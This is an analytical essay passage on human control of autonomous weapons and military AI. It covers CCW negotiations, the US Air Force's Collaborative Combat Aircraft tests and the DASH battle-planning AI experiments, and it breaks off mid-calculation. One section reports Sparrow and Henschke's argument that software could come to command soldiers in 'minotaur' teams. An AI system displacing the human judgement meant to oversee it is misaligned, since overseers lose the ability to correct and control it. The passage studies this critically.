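The brigade could check the valley again at 01:00. If it still finds nobody, the risk for a strike at 02:00 falls to 5 per cent. Or the brigade could give an operator a video link and an abort command. Suppose the operator notices civilians 80 per cent of the time, but the enemy jams the link on half of all missions.

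| Arrangement | Chance of striking with civilians present | Missions lost to jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Check at 22:00 only | 18.5% | 0% |
| Second check at 01:00 | 5% | 0% |
| Abort link, munition attacks if jammed | 11.1% | 0% |
| Abort link, munition turns back if jammed | 1.9% | 50% |
| Second check and abort link, munition attacks if jammed | 3% | 0% |

On these assumptions, if the munition attacks when jammed, a second look before launch protects civilians better than a link that often fails. The link would protect them better only if the enemy jammed fewer than about 9 per cent of missions. If the munition turns back when jammed, civilians are safer still, but half the missions fail and the launchers may fire on the brigade. Choosing between the last two rows requires judging how bad each outcome would be. The numbers are invented, but a real staff could make the same comparison with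 its own estimates.

Judgement-centred orders can also include an expiry time, as this one does at 03:00. But to choose that time, a commander needs some idea of how quickly the valley will change, which is hard to predict because people fleeing a war do not move at a steady rate, such as 5 per cent an hour.

### Certification, distributed agency and command

Some writers think both designs rely too heavily on the human operator. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. People would still decide which targets are legitimate, but a weapon could act on its own only after tests showed that it identifies those targets at least as well as people do. Her reason is that people often make mistakes under pressure. If a tired operator makes more errors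 than the software, requiring the operator's control could kill more civilians.

That is a serious argument, and a requirement for human control should not exempt people from the tests that machines face. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error. The trials must also resemble battle, where an enemy will try to confuse the weapon, and testers might have to start again if the software is retrained. Like Jensen's standard, certification is better suited to recognising targets than to judgements of proportionality.

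Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, questions the assumption that one person makes the decision. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she describes "distributed agency", in which people and machines together shape what happens, for example when software ranks the targets an operator sees. In an earlier study of air defence systems, Bode and Tom Watts found that decades of automation had left operators with a small role that was often impossible to perform well. They argued that armed forces had thereby lowered the accepted standard of human control without public debate.

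This concept describes the ship with eight tracks better than a standard that looks only at the officer's veto. It directs inspectors to the people who wrote the software, chose the default and set the staffing. Spreading agency so widely risks spreading the blame until nobody bears much of it. Armed forces could reduce that risk by naming a person responsible for each of those choices, which the concept itself doesn't do.

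Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher, defends making decisions early in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. While there was time to think carefully, a commander would write a similar "advance control directive", authorising what an autonomous system may do in future situations that move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow attentively. For the valley, such a directive might cover what the munition should do if a bus arrives, the link fails or a launcher moves into the village.

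The proposal improves on a simple launch order because it makes the commander think about what could go wrong and leaves a record for investigators. The medical comparison is imperfect, however, because patients make directives about their own bodies, while the people in the valley have agreed to nothing. A doctor reading a directive at the bedside can also notice that it did not anticipate the present case. The munition would have to apply its directive alone, unless the commander had set it to wait for a person whenever something unexpected happened.

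### Judgement and control in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for thirty days over the next three years, and much of the argument was about how to put judgement and control in one sentence.

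Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 draft would have banned weapons that operated without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. By December 2025 the ban had been removed, leaving only a statement that such judgement and control were needed to ensure compliance with the law. The change was important because the ban would have made control a separate requirement, whereas the later wording treated it as a way of meeting existing ones.

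At a consultation in May 2025, United States delegates opposed treating "judgement and control" as a single package (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In September, states were still arguing about what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), though 42 of them said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate.

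At the final session, which ended on 4 September 2026, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel, Britain and Japan supported the change. Israel's delegate said the original order could imply that people control a weapon continuously, whereas they may exercise their judgement earlier, when they design it, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain said human mechanisms are only some of the controls a force may need.

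Norway, Pakistan and China preferred the original wording. Pakistan's delegate worried that without the word "human" before "control", the text might suggest that a machine could control itself. The worry was plausible, since Finland's delegate said later in the same meeting that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack when no person could. China wanted human control at the centre and regarded judgement as part of it, but it objected that the draft's limits on duration and area, which are among the main ways of exercising control, were too restrictive.

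States disagreed more substantially over what people must be able to do after making a judgement. The chair's draft let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined that the weapon's use would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could make this determination in good faith and satisfy the paragraph without having any means of restraining the weapon. Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to put their judgement into effect. In the valley mission example, Ireland's proposal would require parts of both orders, while the judgement-centred order alone could satisfy the chair's wording. Israel thought even the chair's wording went too far, because it might require a person to make a determination before each use.

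The group adopted its report with the reversed order. At a preparatory meeting the following week (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the US delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying them. France said limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission were among the things still missing. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch nonetheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

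The report also defines the weapons it covers as those that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair explained how this definition applies when people have already chosen a group of targets. An attack on one particular group of launchers that the brigade's staff had identified could fall outside the definition, but sending the munition after any launcher of that type would fall inside it. This is close to the American line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. But the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a munition that could search for and attack a whole class of targets but is sent to attack only one group.

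EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the definition, read literally, could cover a distant sensor or a piece of analytical software because it might supply information to an autonomous weapon. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Under the literal reading, states might have to review such software as part of a weapon, which would close some of the gap in US policy on software that only gives advice. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

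The conference that could have opened treaty negotiations on the text met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations. On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both Russia and the United States. Russia had said in September that it accepted human control in principle, but that each state should choose its own forms of control and that the case for new restrictions was unconvincing.

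Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. In September, Russia, South Korea, India and South Africa warned against moving or splitting the talks. South Africa, unlike Russia, wanted the CCW to begin negotiating a treaty at once.

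## How do a pilot and an armed drone share the decision to fire?

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to fly with its crewed fighters. The Air Force promises that a person will make every decision to release a weapon from a CCA. This is stricter than US policy on autonomous weapons, under which a commander may approve a mission without anyone approving each shot. But a lot can happen between a pilot's order and a missile launch, and the Air Force has not explained how much of it the pilot will judge.

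The first two models are Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. The Air Force ordered production versions of both in June 2026 and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032, as Rogoway reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). At first they will mainly fight other aircraft, carrying extra missiles and sensors so that fewer pilots have to go near the enemy.

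### What an order leaves to the software

Each drone has two kinds of software. Flight autonomy handles basic or preplanned operations, such as taking off, following a flight path and landing. Mission autonomy turns a pilot's short directions into more complex actions. Shield AI, one of the suppliers, says its mission software can route an aircraft around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and finish a mission without human intervention, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

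Early in 2026, an F-22 pilot tested such orders on an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that stands in for the CCA. The pilot told it to manoeuvre, adjust its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and attack simulated threats, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). On a combat air patrol, an aircraft circles in an assigned area, ready to intercept aircraft that enter it. A pilot who orders one may leave the software to work out the speed, the turns and where to point the radar.

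Most of these details are routine, but some can affect whether anyone has to shoot. If the software flies the drone close to an enemy fighter for a better look, the enemy may open fire. The pilot then has to decide how to respond to a fight that the drone's route started.

Pilots may also have to learn how different suppliers' mission software interprets the same order. The U.S. Air Force has set a common standard so that it can put any compliant supplier's software on any compliant aircraft, and in June it opened a competition among six suppliers. This protects it from depending on one company. But a pilot who knows how far one supplier's software will chase an intruder during a patrol can't assume that another's will turn back at the same point.

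### The July 2026 test

A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for hitting aircraft beyond visual range, over the Mojave Desert in California. An official photograph, Healy's *Test phase* (2026), dates the flight to 10 July 2026. The target, which the Air Force calls "digital", was a simulated aircraft, so the missile had nothing physical to hit.

*YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's account of the shot. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of the Air Force, said the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give more details, citing operational security (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, Breaking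 Defense, 2026).

The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying the tests showed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These two statements are hard to reconcile at first sight.

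Both statements can be true if the operator's decision to release the weapon is the order to engage, and the software carries out the other steps. The Air Force has not published the steps of its "weapon employment sequence". In a crewed fighter, they would normally include choosing a missile, giving it the target's position, flying to where it can reach the target, and releasing it. The table applies this reading to the July test.

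| Step | What the machine did | What a person decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Set the parameters** | Stored the limits | What the aircraft might do, though the limits are not public |
| **Fly out** | Took off and flew to the range | To begin the mission |
| **Receive a target** | Took in a track | Perhaps nothing, as the target was simulated |
| **Order the attack** | Received the order | To engage this target |
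| **Prepare the shot** | Probably readied the missile and reached a firing position | Unknown |
| **Release** | Fired the missile | Unknown whether the operator approved a second time |
| **Guide the missile** | Tracked the simulated target | Unknown whether anyone could still intervene |

The time between the order and the release matters most, because the situation can change. Suppose a pilot orders a drone to attack one particular bomber within two minutes and from less than 40 kilometres away. Ninety seconds later the drone comes within range, just as an airliner crosses behind the bomber. If the drone needs a second approval, the pilot can hold fire. Otherwise the drone will launch, because the shot is within both limits. The pilot could have added a rule against firing with other aircraft nearby, but would have had to think of it beforehand.

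In both cases a human selected the target, so the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under US policy. It would count as autonomous if the parameters let it attack any enemy aircraft in an area, which the Air Force's promise appears to rule out.

It is not clear where the operator sat in July, but it was probably not in a fighter's cockpit. D'Urso reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) that the fighters flying beside the drones over the summer had not been controlling them, and that an F-22 pilot first directed a YFQ-44A in early October. That pilot gave one drone "high-level tactical directives", and its software carried out simulated combat tasks. In the published US tests, then, a CCA has fired a real missile and a fighter pilot has directed a CCA, but not on the same flight. Stassis reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes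 first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026) that when the YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November, it too was shooting at a digital target.

Accounts differ even on whether the July missile had a live warhead. An Air Force spokesperson called it inert in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, but The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) pointed out a yellow band on it, which normally marks an explosive warhead. The type of warhead makes little difference to who decided what. It matters much more that the Air Force has not said where the target track came from, what the parameters were or whether the operator could cancel.

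The promise has become broader. In February the Air Force said only that a human keeps authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force begins adding weapons to CCA drone flight tests*. The July version drops that limit. But it is still a statement in a press release, and a later commander could change it without breaking the policy on autonomous weapons.

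### Several drones and one pilot

The Air Force has not settled how many drones one pilot will direct. Officials and companies have suggested numbers from three to eight, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's acquisition office, said at a conference on 1 December that the mental load was already "literally overwhelming" operators.

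If each drone needs a 15-second decision from a fighter pilot every two minutes, three drones would take up 45 seconds of that time. Eight would take up all of it, leaving the pilot no time to fly the fighter. The requests would also tend to bunch, since drones flying into the same fight meet the enemy at about the same time. If all eight requests arrived at once, the pilot would take 105 seconds to get to the last one. A drone that performs badly adds to the load, because a pilot who stops trusting it may start to micromanage it.

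Cropsey wants the decision about what to shoot to be "largely intuitive" and compares a good interface to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. That simplicity is a sensible aim for steering drones but riskier for deciding to kill someone. A phone is simple to use only because its designers hide most of what it is doing, and a pilot may need one of the hidden details, such as the fact that two sensors identify the target differently. The designers would have to predict which details matter in a fight they have not seen.

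Play calling, with one order for several drones, would reduce the number of decisions, but the pilot would know less about each target.

### The drone's own sensors

A drone ahead of its pilot may be the only aircraft that can detect the target. The pilot might then see only an on-screen symbol that the drone's software has already labelled hostile. In trials with an F-22, the MQ-20 drone used its onboard sensors to make some decisions by itself, according to Defense Magazine's *USAF Achieves Breakthrough*.

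Fighter pilots have long fired at aircraft they cannot see, often using tracks from someone else's radar. The Air Force told reporters that it will use weapons on the CCA as it would on a crewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. Distance alone is therefore not a new objection, but software may now choose where the sensor goes, interpret what it detects and then carry out the attack, with no second crew who might notice a mistake.

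More drones help only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a drone labels a friendly aircraft hostile 5 per cent of the time. If two drones make independent errors, both will be wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if they run the same software and make errors in the same situations, or if one passes its label to the other, the chance could stay at 5 per cent. The pilot would see two hostile symbols in either case. A useful display would therefore show how many sensors had actually detected the target, and which aircraft they were on.

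### When the data link fails

The Air Force says the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". It cannot guarantee this, because an enemy will try to jam the data link. It could guarantee that a drone without a link will not fire, but it has not said whether the drones will work that way.

The loitering munition in the valley posed the same choice. Jamming would disarm a drone that holds fire, but nobody could call off one that finishes an attack the pilot has already ordered. An order also goes out of date sooner in air combat. At a closing speed of 500 metres a second, a drone and its target come 15 kilometres closer in half a minute. In that time another aircraft can easily enter the area, or headquarters can order a ceasefire.

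As a compromise, an order could stay valid for a short time after the link is lost, but only against the target the pilot selected, so the drone would never choose a new target while out of contact. The Air Force could then keep most of its promise, but it would have to drop the words "at all times".

### Evidence on workload and trust

Much of the public research on how fighter pilots work with combat autonomy comes from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The programme used dogfights, or close combat between fighters, as its test problem. DARPA's *ACE* said the agency would measure, calibrate, increase and predict human trust in combat autonomy. If a pilot already trusts the software too much, calibrating that trust means lowering it, which conflicts with the aim of increasing it.

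Researchers led by the company SoarTech estimated pilots' trust from how they interacted with the system and from physiological data. They planned to compare that trust with what the dogfighting algorithms could do, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The comparison is essential because measurements of pilots alone cannot show whether their trust is warranted. A pilot who keeps checking on software that never makes mistakes trusts it too little, while one who looks away from unreliable software trusts it too much.

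In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell added what they call an attention calibration system. The DARPA programme partly funded their work. With the system, pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. This is encouraging for Cropsey's problem because it suggests that good design can reduce pilots' workload without worsening their performance.

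This research is weaker evidence about pilots who direct a CCA. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) describes the arrangement the research is aimed at, in which an AI flies the fighter while the pilot in the cockpit does other tasks. That pilot can feel the aircraft turn and has a strong personal interest in noticing when it is about to crash. A pilot directing three drones many kilometres away has neither advantage. Everyone in a practice dogfight also knows from the start who the opponent is, so it provides little evidence about whether a pilot would notice that the software had picked the wrong aircraft.

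Trust also changes with experience. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023. It tracks how people's trust in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot formed, lasted or declined, and how their behaviour changed with it. One implication is that a single questionnaire after a demonstration would be a poor guide to how a squadron will treat its drones a year later. But the analysis covered only normal flights, in which nobody was trying to deceive the aircraft or shoot it down.

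The 2026 flights with F-22s show that a drone can carry out a fighter pilot's orders. The Air Force does not appear to have published any workload or trust measurements from those flights. In the most useful experiment, researchers would give pilots some wrong target labels, vary the number of drones, and count how many of the errors the pilots caught.

### Australia's MQ-28 and Ukraine's drones

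Australia carried out a more realistic test seven months before the YFQ-44A fired. On 8 December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 at the Woomera range, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025). A crewed F/A-18F fighter flying with the Ghost Bat found and tracked the target, and the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot.

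This division of work relieves two of the strains on a pilot. A crewed aircraft supplied the target data, so the MQ-28 was not the only source of evidence for its own attack, and the people who approved the shot were not also flying a fighter. However, three aircraft had to stay in contact, which would be much harder under jamming. The test also involved only one drone and one target, which everyone knew to be a target. In a real battle, the radar aircraft's crew might have dozens of requests to consider.

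Ukraine has a cheaper solution to jamming. Many of its attack drones are small aircraft that an operator steers by video into a vehicle or a trench. The link often fails near the end of the flight because there is a jammer near the target or the drone has dropped below the radio horizon. With terminal guidance, the operator marks the target on the video while the link still works. The software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the target, with or without a signal.

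A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses its link 500 metres from its target flies by itself for 25 seconds. In that time nobody can call it off if soldiers beside the target vehicle surrender, and the software may lose track of the vehicle and steer towards a similar one next to it. But the operator has usually seen the target on video less than a minute before the drone hits it. A pilot directing a far more sophisticated collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) might approve an attack after seeing the target only as a symbol on a display. In this respect the small drone can allow more human judgement, even though its operator loses all control at the end.

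The comparison also depends on how good the video is. An operator may learn no more from a blurred picture of a lorry than from a symbol, and the guidance software does not make the operator look carefully before marking the lorry.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

In all these systems a person gives the order and a machine carries it out. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls such teams "centaurs", after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many future teams software will choose the goals and people will do the physical work. They call these teams "minotaurs", after the creature with a bull's head on a human body.

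They argue that machines can more easily replace the officer who picks the targets than the soldiers who haul the ammunition. Software is already good at combining sensor data and ranking targets, while robots struggle with mud, stairs and loading a gun. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with algorithms telling workers what to fetch and where to find it.

Sparrow and Henschke think machines could end up in charge without armies ever deciding to put them there. Software would at first only give advice. Once it was usually right and could draw on more sensors than any soldier, a soldier who overruled it would endanger their comrades, so soldiers would gradually come to treat its advice as orders. Faster battles would add to the pressure to let machines decide, because a force that waited for human decisions would lose to one that didn't.

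Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that uncrewed systems have done best in the air, where there are few obstacles and no objects to handle. This limits how well their argument fits the CCA. The drone needs no human body in flight, so if software took over choosing targets, the drone would be an autonomous weapon rather than a minotaur. They reply that people still load and repair such weapons, so the ground crew serves as the minotaur's human body. That seems too broad, since ground crews also load and repair ordinary fighters, and no one thinks those aircraft command them.

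The crewed fighter is a better candidate. Suppose the software that directs the drones also gives the F-22 pilot instructions on where to fly, which target to take and when to shoot. The pilot would officially command the formation but in practice would follow the software's instructions, as the drones do. Cropsey's wish for faster, more intuitive decisions could lead to this if accepting the proposal on the screen were always the easiest response.

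Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the Phalanx gun is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it. But people can agree with good advice and still be in charge. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a careful pilot and a careless one will both accept its advice at least 99 times. They differ only in the remaining case, so the test of whether pilots are in charge is how often they refuse when the software is wrong. There are no public figures on this for the CCA or the MQ-28.

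The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the team, as Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge. A Ukrainian operator who finds a vehicle on video and marks it is directing the machine. If software at headquarters had sent the operator to that vehicle, and the operator had no real option to choose another, the larger team would look more like a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke cite reports that Ukraine has used software to allocate targets to its artillery. This is a stronger example of a minotaur than the drones, because gun crews do the physical work. The team would still be a centaur if an officer reviewed the allocations and sometimes changed them.

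Sparrow and Henschke think the moral case for minotaurs, teams in which a machine commands humans, is strong because such teams might win more battles and cause fewer deaths from friendly fire. One objection is that a machine that sends soldiers to die may treat them as mere tools. Another is that it cannot give them reasons as a human commander could. Sparrow and Henschke find both objections hard to sustain, since human commanders also send soldiers to die, sometimes for reasons they cannot share. They also point out that anyone who thinks a machine should never give a soldier orders will find it difficult to explain why a machine may kill a soldier.

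A CCA pilot's willingness to overrule the software would depend heavily on what happens after a refusal. If a pilot overrules it and a colleague dies, investigators will have a recording that shows the software was right, whereas a pilot who follows wrong advice can say that anyone else would have done the same. An air force that wants its pilots to use their judgement would have to protect those who refuse for good reasons, even if they turn out to be wrong.

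## Do people plan better with machines than alone?

A pilot directing armed drones may have only seconds to respond to the software, but planning staffs usually have longer and can compare several courses of action before anyone takes off. In a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, the US Air Force has been testing whether software helps with this work. Most of the participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. Developers get a week or two to write tools for one step of the battle managers' work, and the Air Force then compares the results with what people do unaided.

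The first round, in April 2025, covered the early step of deciding which actions toward an object are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue and resupply. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that US and Canadian battle managers worked with four companies and a military coding team. The battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software. Teams using the software made decisions seven times faster on average. The software itself responded to more than twice as many problems as unaided people and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

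The battle managers worked unaided first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Starting half of the crews with the software would have controlled for this. However, a few days' practice is unlikely to explain all of a seven-fold gain.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the summer of 2025, DASH 2 moved on to choosing weapons for a target. A captain quoted in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) explained that this is slow because an attack may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft gathering intelligence and a data link between them. Six companies and a military team wrote the tools.

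Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, said the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people generated three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) worked out the rates:

- software: 10 plans / 8 seconds = 1.25 plans a second
- people: 3 plans / 960 seconds = 0.003125 plans a second
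- ratio: 1.25 / 0.003125 = 400

The software produced 3.3 times as many plans and delivered them 120 times sooner, making it about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave different figures. He said that recommendations came 16 times faster, with 30 times as many solutions. He may have been averaging over more tools or problems.

None of these figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the plans. If an officer spends one minute checking each of the ten plans, the batch takes 608 seconds, or about 61 seconds a plan. People working alone took 320 seconds a plan, so the machine's speed advantage falls from 400-fold to about five-fold, assuming the human plans need no further check. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions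 to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer reading one tool's solutions in another hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each.

Someone did need to check the plans, because some would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. Infrared seekers home in on heat, which cloud can hide. The plan would look sensible to anyone who compared only the weapon and the target, so to reject it an officer had to know that the sky was overcast and how cloud affects the weapon.

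The human check in this case supplied a missing fact. The software made a wrong prediction about whether the weapon would work, and nobody had to reconsider whether the target was worth attacking. Developers can fix such errors by adding weather data, as Claude expected them to do. Henley reports that one change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. But developers can add only the factors they know about, and they may not learn of a missing one until an officer notices it.

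Claude also gave a reason for keeping people involved that would still apply with better data. He said that at some point there has to be "a human to decide this is the right thing to do".

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force general Luke Cropsey suggested keeping the software's tasks narrow, so that people have a rough idea of the right answer and can check the output against it. This probably works for matching weapons to targets, which battle managers have done for years. It works less well when a plan combines aircraft, satellites and jamming, because no single officer knows all three well. The problems in the next round were of this kind.

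### 97 per cent against 48

In DASH 3, in September 2025, seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The task was now to produce whole plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. The problems ranged from familiar ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was drifting. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met the standard.

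This compares the best tool with typical people, and Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores. The highest of several scores tends to be inflated by luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 80 per cent chance of being viable, the highest score would average about 91 per cent. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. If all seven tools were only as good as the people, at 48 per cent, the highest score would average about 63 per cent. So the best tool probably outperformed these participants on these problems, but the gap between an average tool and an average crew could be much smaller than 49 points.

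The conditions were also hard on the people. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put operators under stress and outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written guidance for the software. The tool's time of under a minute presumably doesn't include this preparation.

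In a real war, staffs will also face strange problems when they are tired and rushed, so the test was fairly reasonable. But it provides little evidence about how the software would compare with an experienced crew planning a routine airstrike on its own network.

The Air Force, which wants to buy such tools, evaluated the plans itself. Neither account gives the scoring criteria or makes clear whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. The 97 per cent figure would be more convincing if independent scorers had judged the plans without knowing their source.

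The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A high score in DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had solved the problem seen in DASH 2, where the plan with the infrared weapon failed because of cloud. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, or invented output, but a plan can leave out the weather without inventing anything. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

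### Linking the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three steps in an experiment called MASH, the "multi" version of DASH. One tool recommended actions, a second matched weapons to them and a third built the full plan. Space Force personnel joined the battle managers in testing the tools and reporting flaws to the developers. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one participant's impression, and the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said data analysis was continuing and "initial trends" showed faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

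When tools are linked, an early mistake can carry through to the final plan. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of the time. The Air Force's model breaks producing an executable plan into 13 steps. Even if each step were right 97 per cent of the time, only 0.97¹³ ≈ 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors. People could check the output between steps, but planning would then be slower.

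The Air Force announced the latest round on 8 September 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The organisers ran trials with and without the companies' software, but *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others do, and that the programme was moving towards problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score, because two good officers may reasonably choose different plans.

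Most of the numbers from these rounds describe software working alone, and so don't directly answer whether people plan better with it.

| Round | Software compared with people | People with software compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | Three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate | Decisions seven times faster |
| **Summer 2025** | About 400 times as many plans per second, similar accuracy | Tested, but no separate figures |
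| **September 2025** | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people | No figures |
| **May 2026** | No figures | Five or six taskings in the time of one, on one captain's account |
| **Announced September 2026** | No figures | Less mental effort, but no numbers |

The 97 per cent figure from DASH 3 does not show whether a crew using the best tool would do better or worse than the tool alone. One lieutenant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that crews improved some plans, though they may also have made others worse.

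### Why a team can do worse than its better member

Civilian researchers have often tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. These figures are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

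Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. More than 95 per cent of the systems they studied left the final decision to people. In one set of experiments, the AI was right about which hotel reviews were fake 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The AI also scored 73 per cent at identifying birds, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Across all the experiments, the combination gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people were stronger, and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

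DASH 3 looks more like the hotel reviews. Suppose an officer reviews 100 plans from the best tool, of which 97 are viable. The officer catches 80 per cent of the bad plans but also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. On average, the officer approves 87.3 good plans and 0.6 bad ones, and rejects 12.1. If the officer replaces each rejected plan with their own, and 48 per cent of those are viable, the final set has

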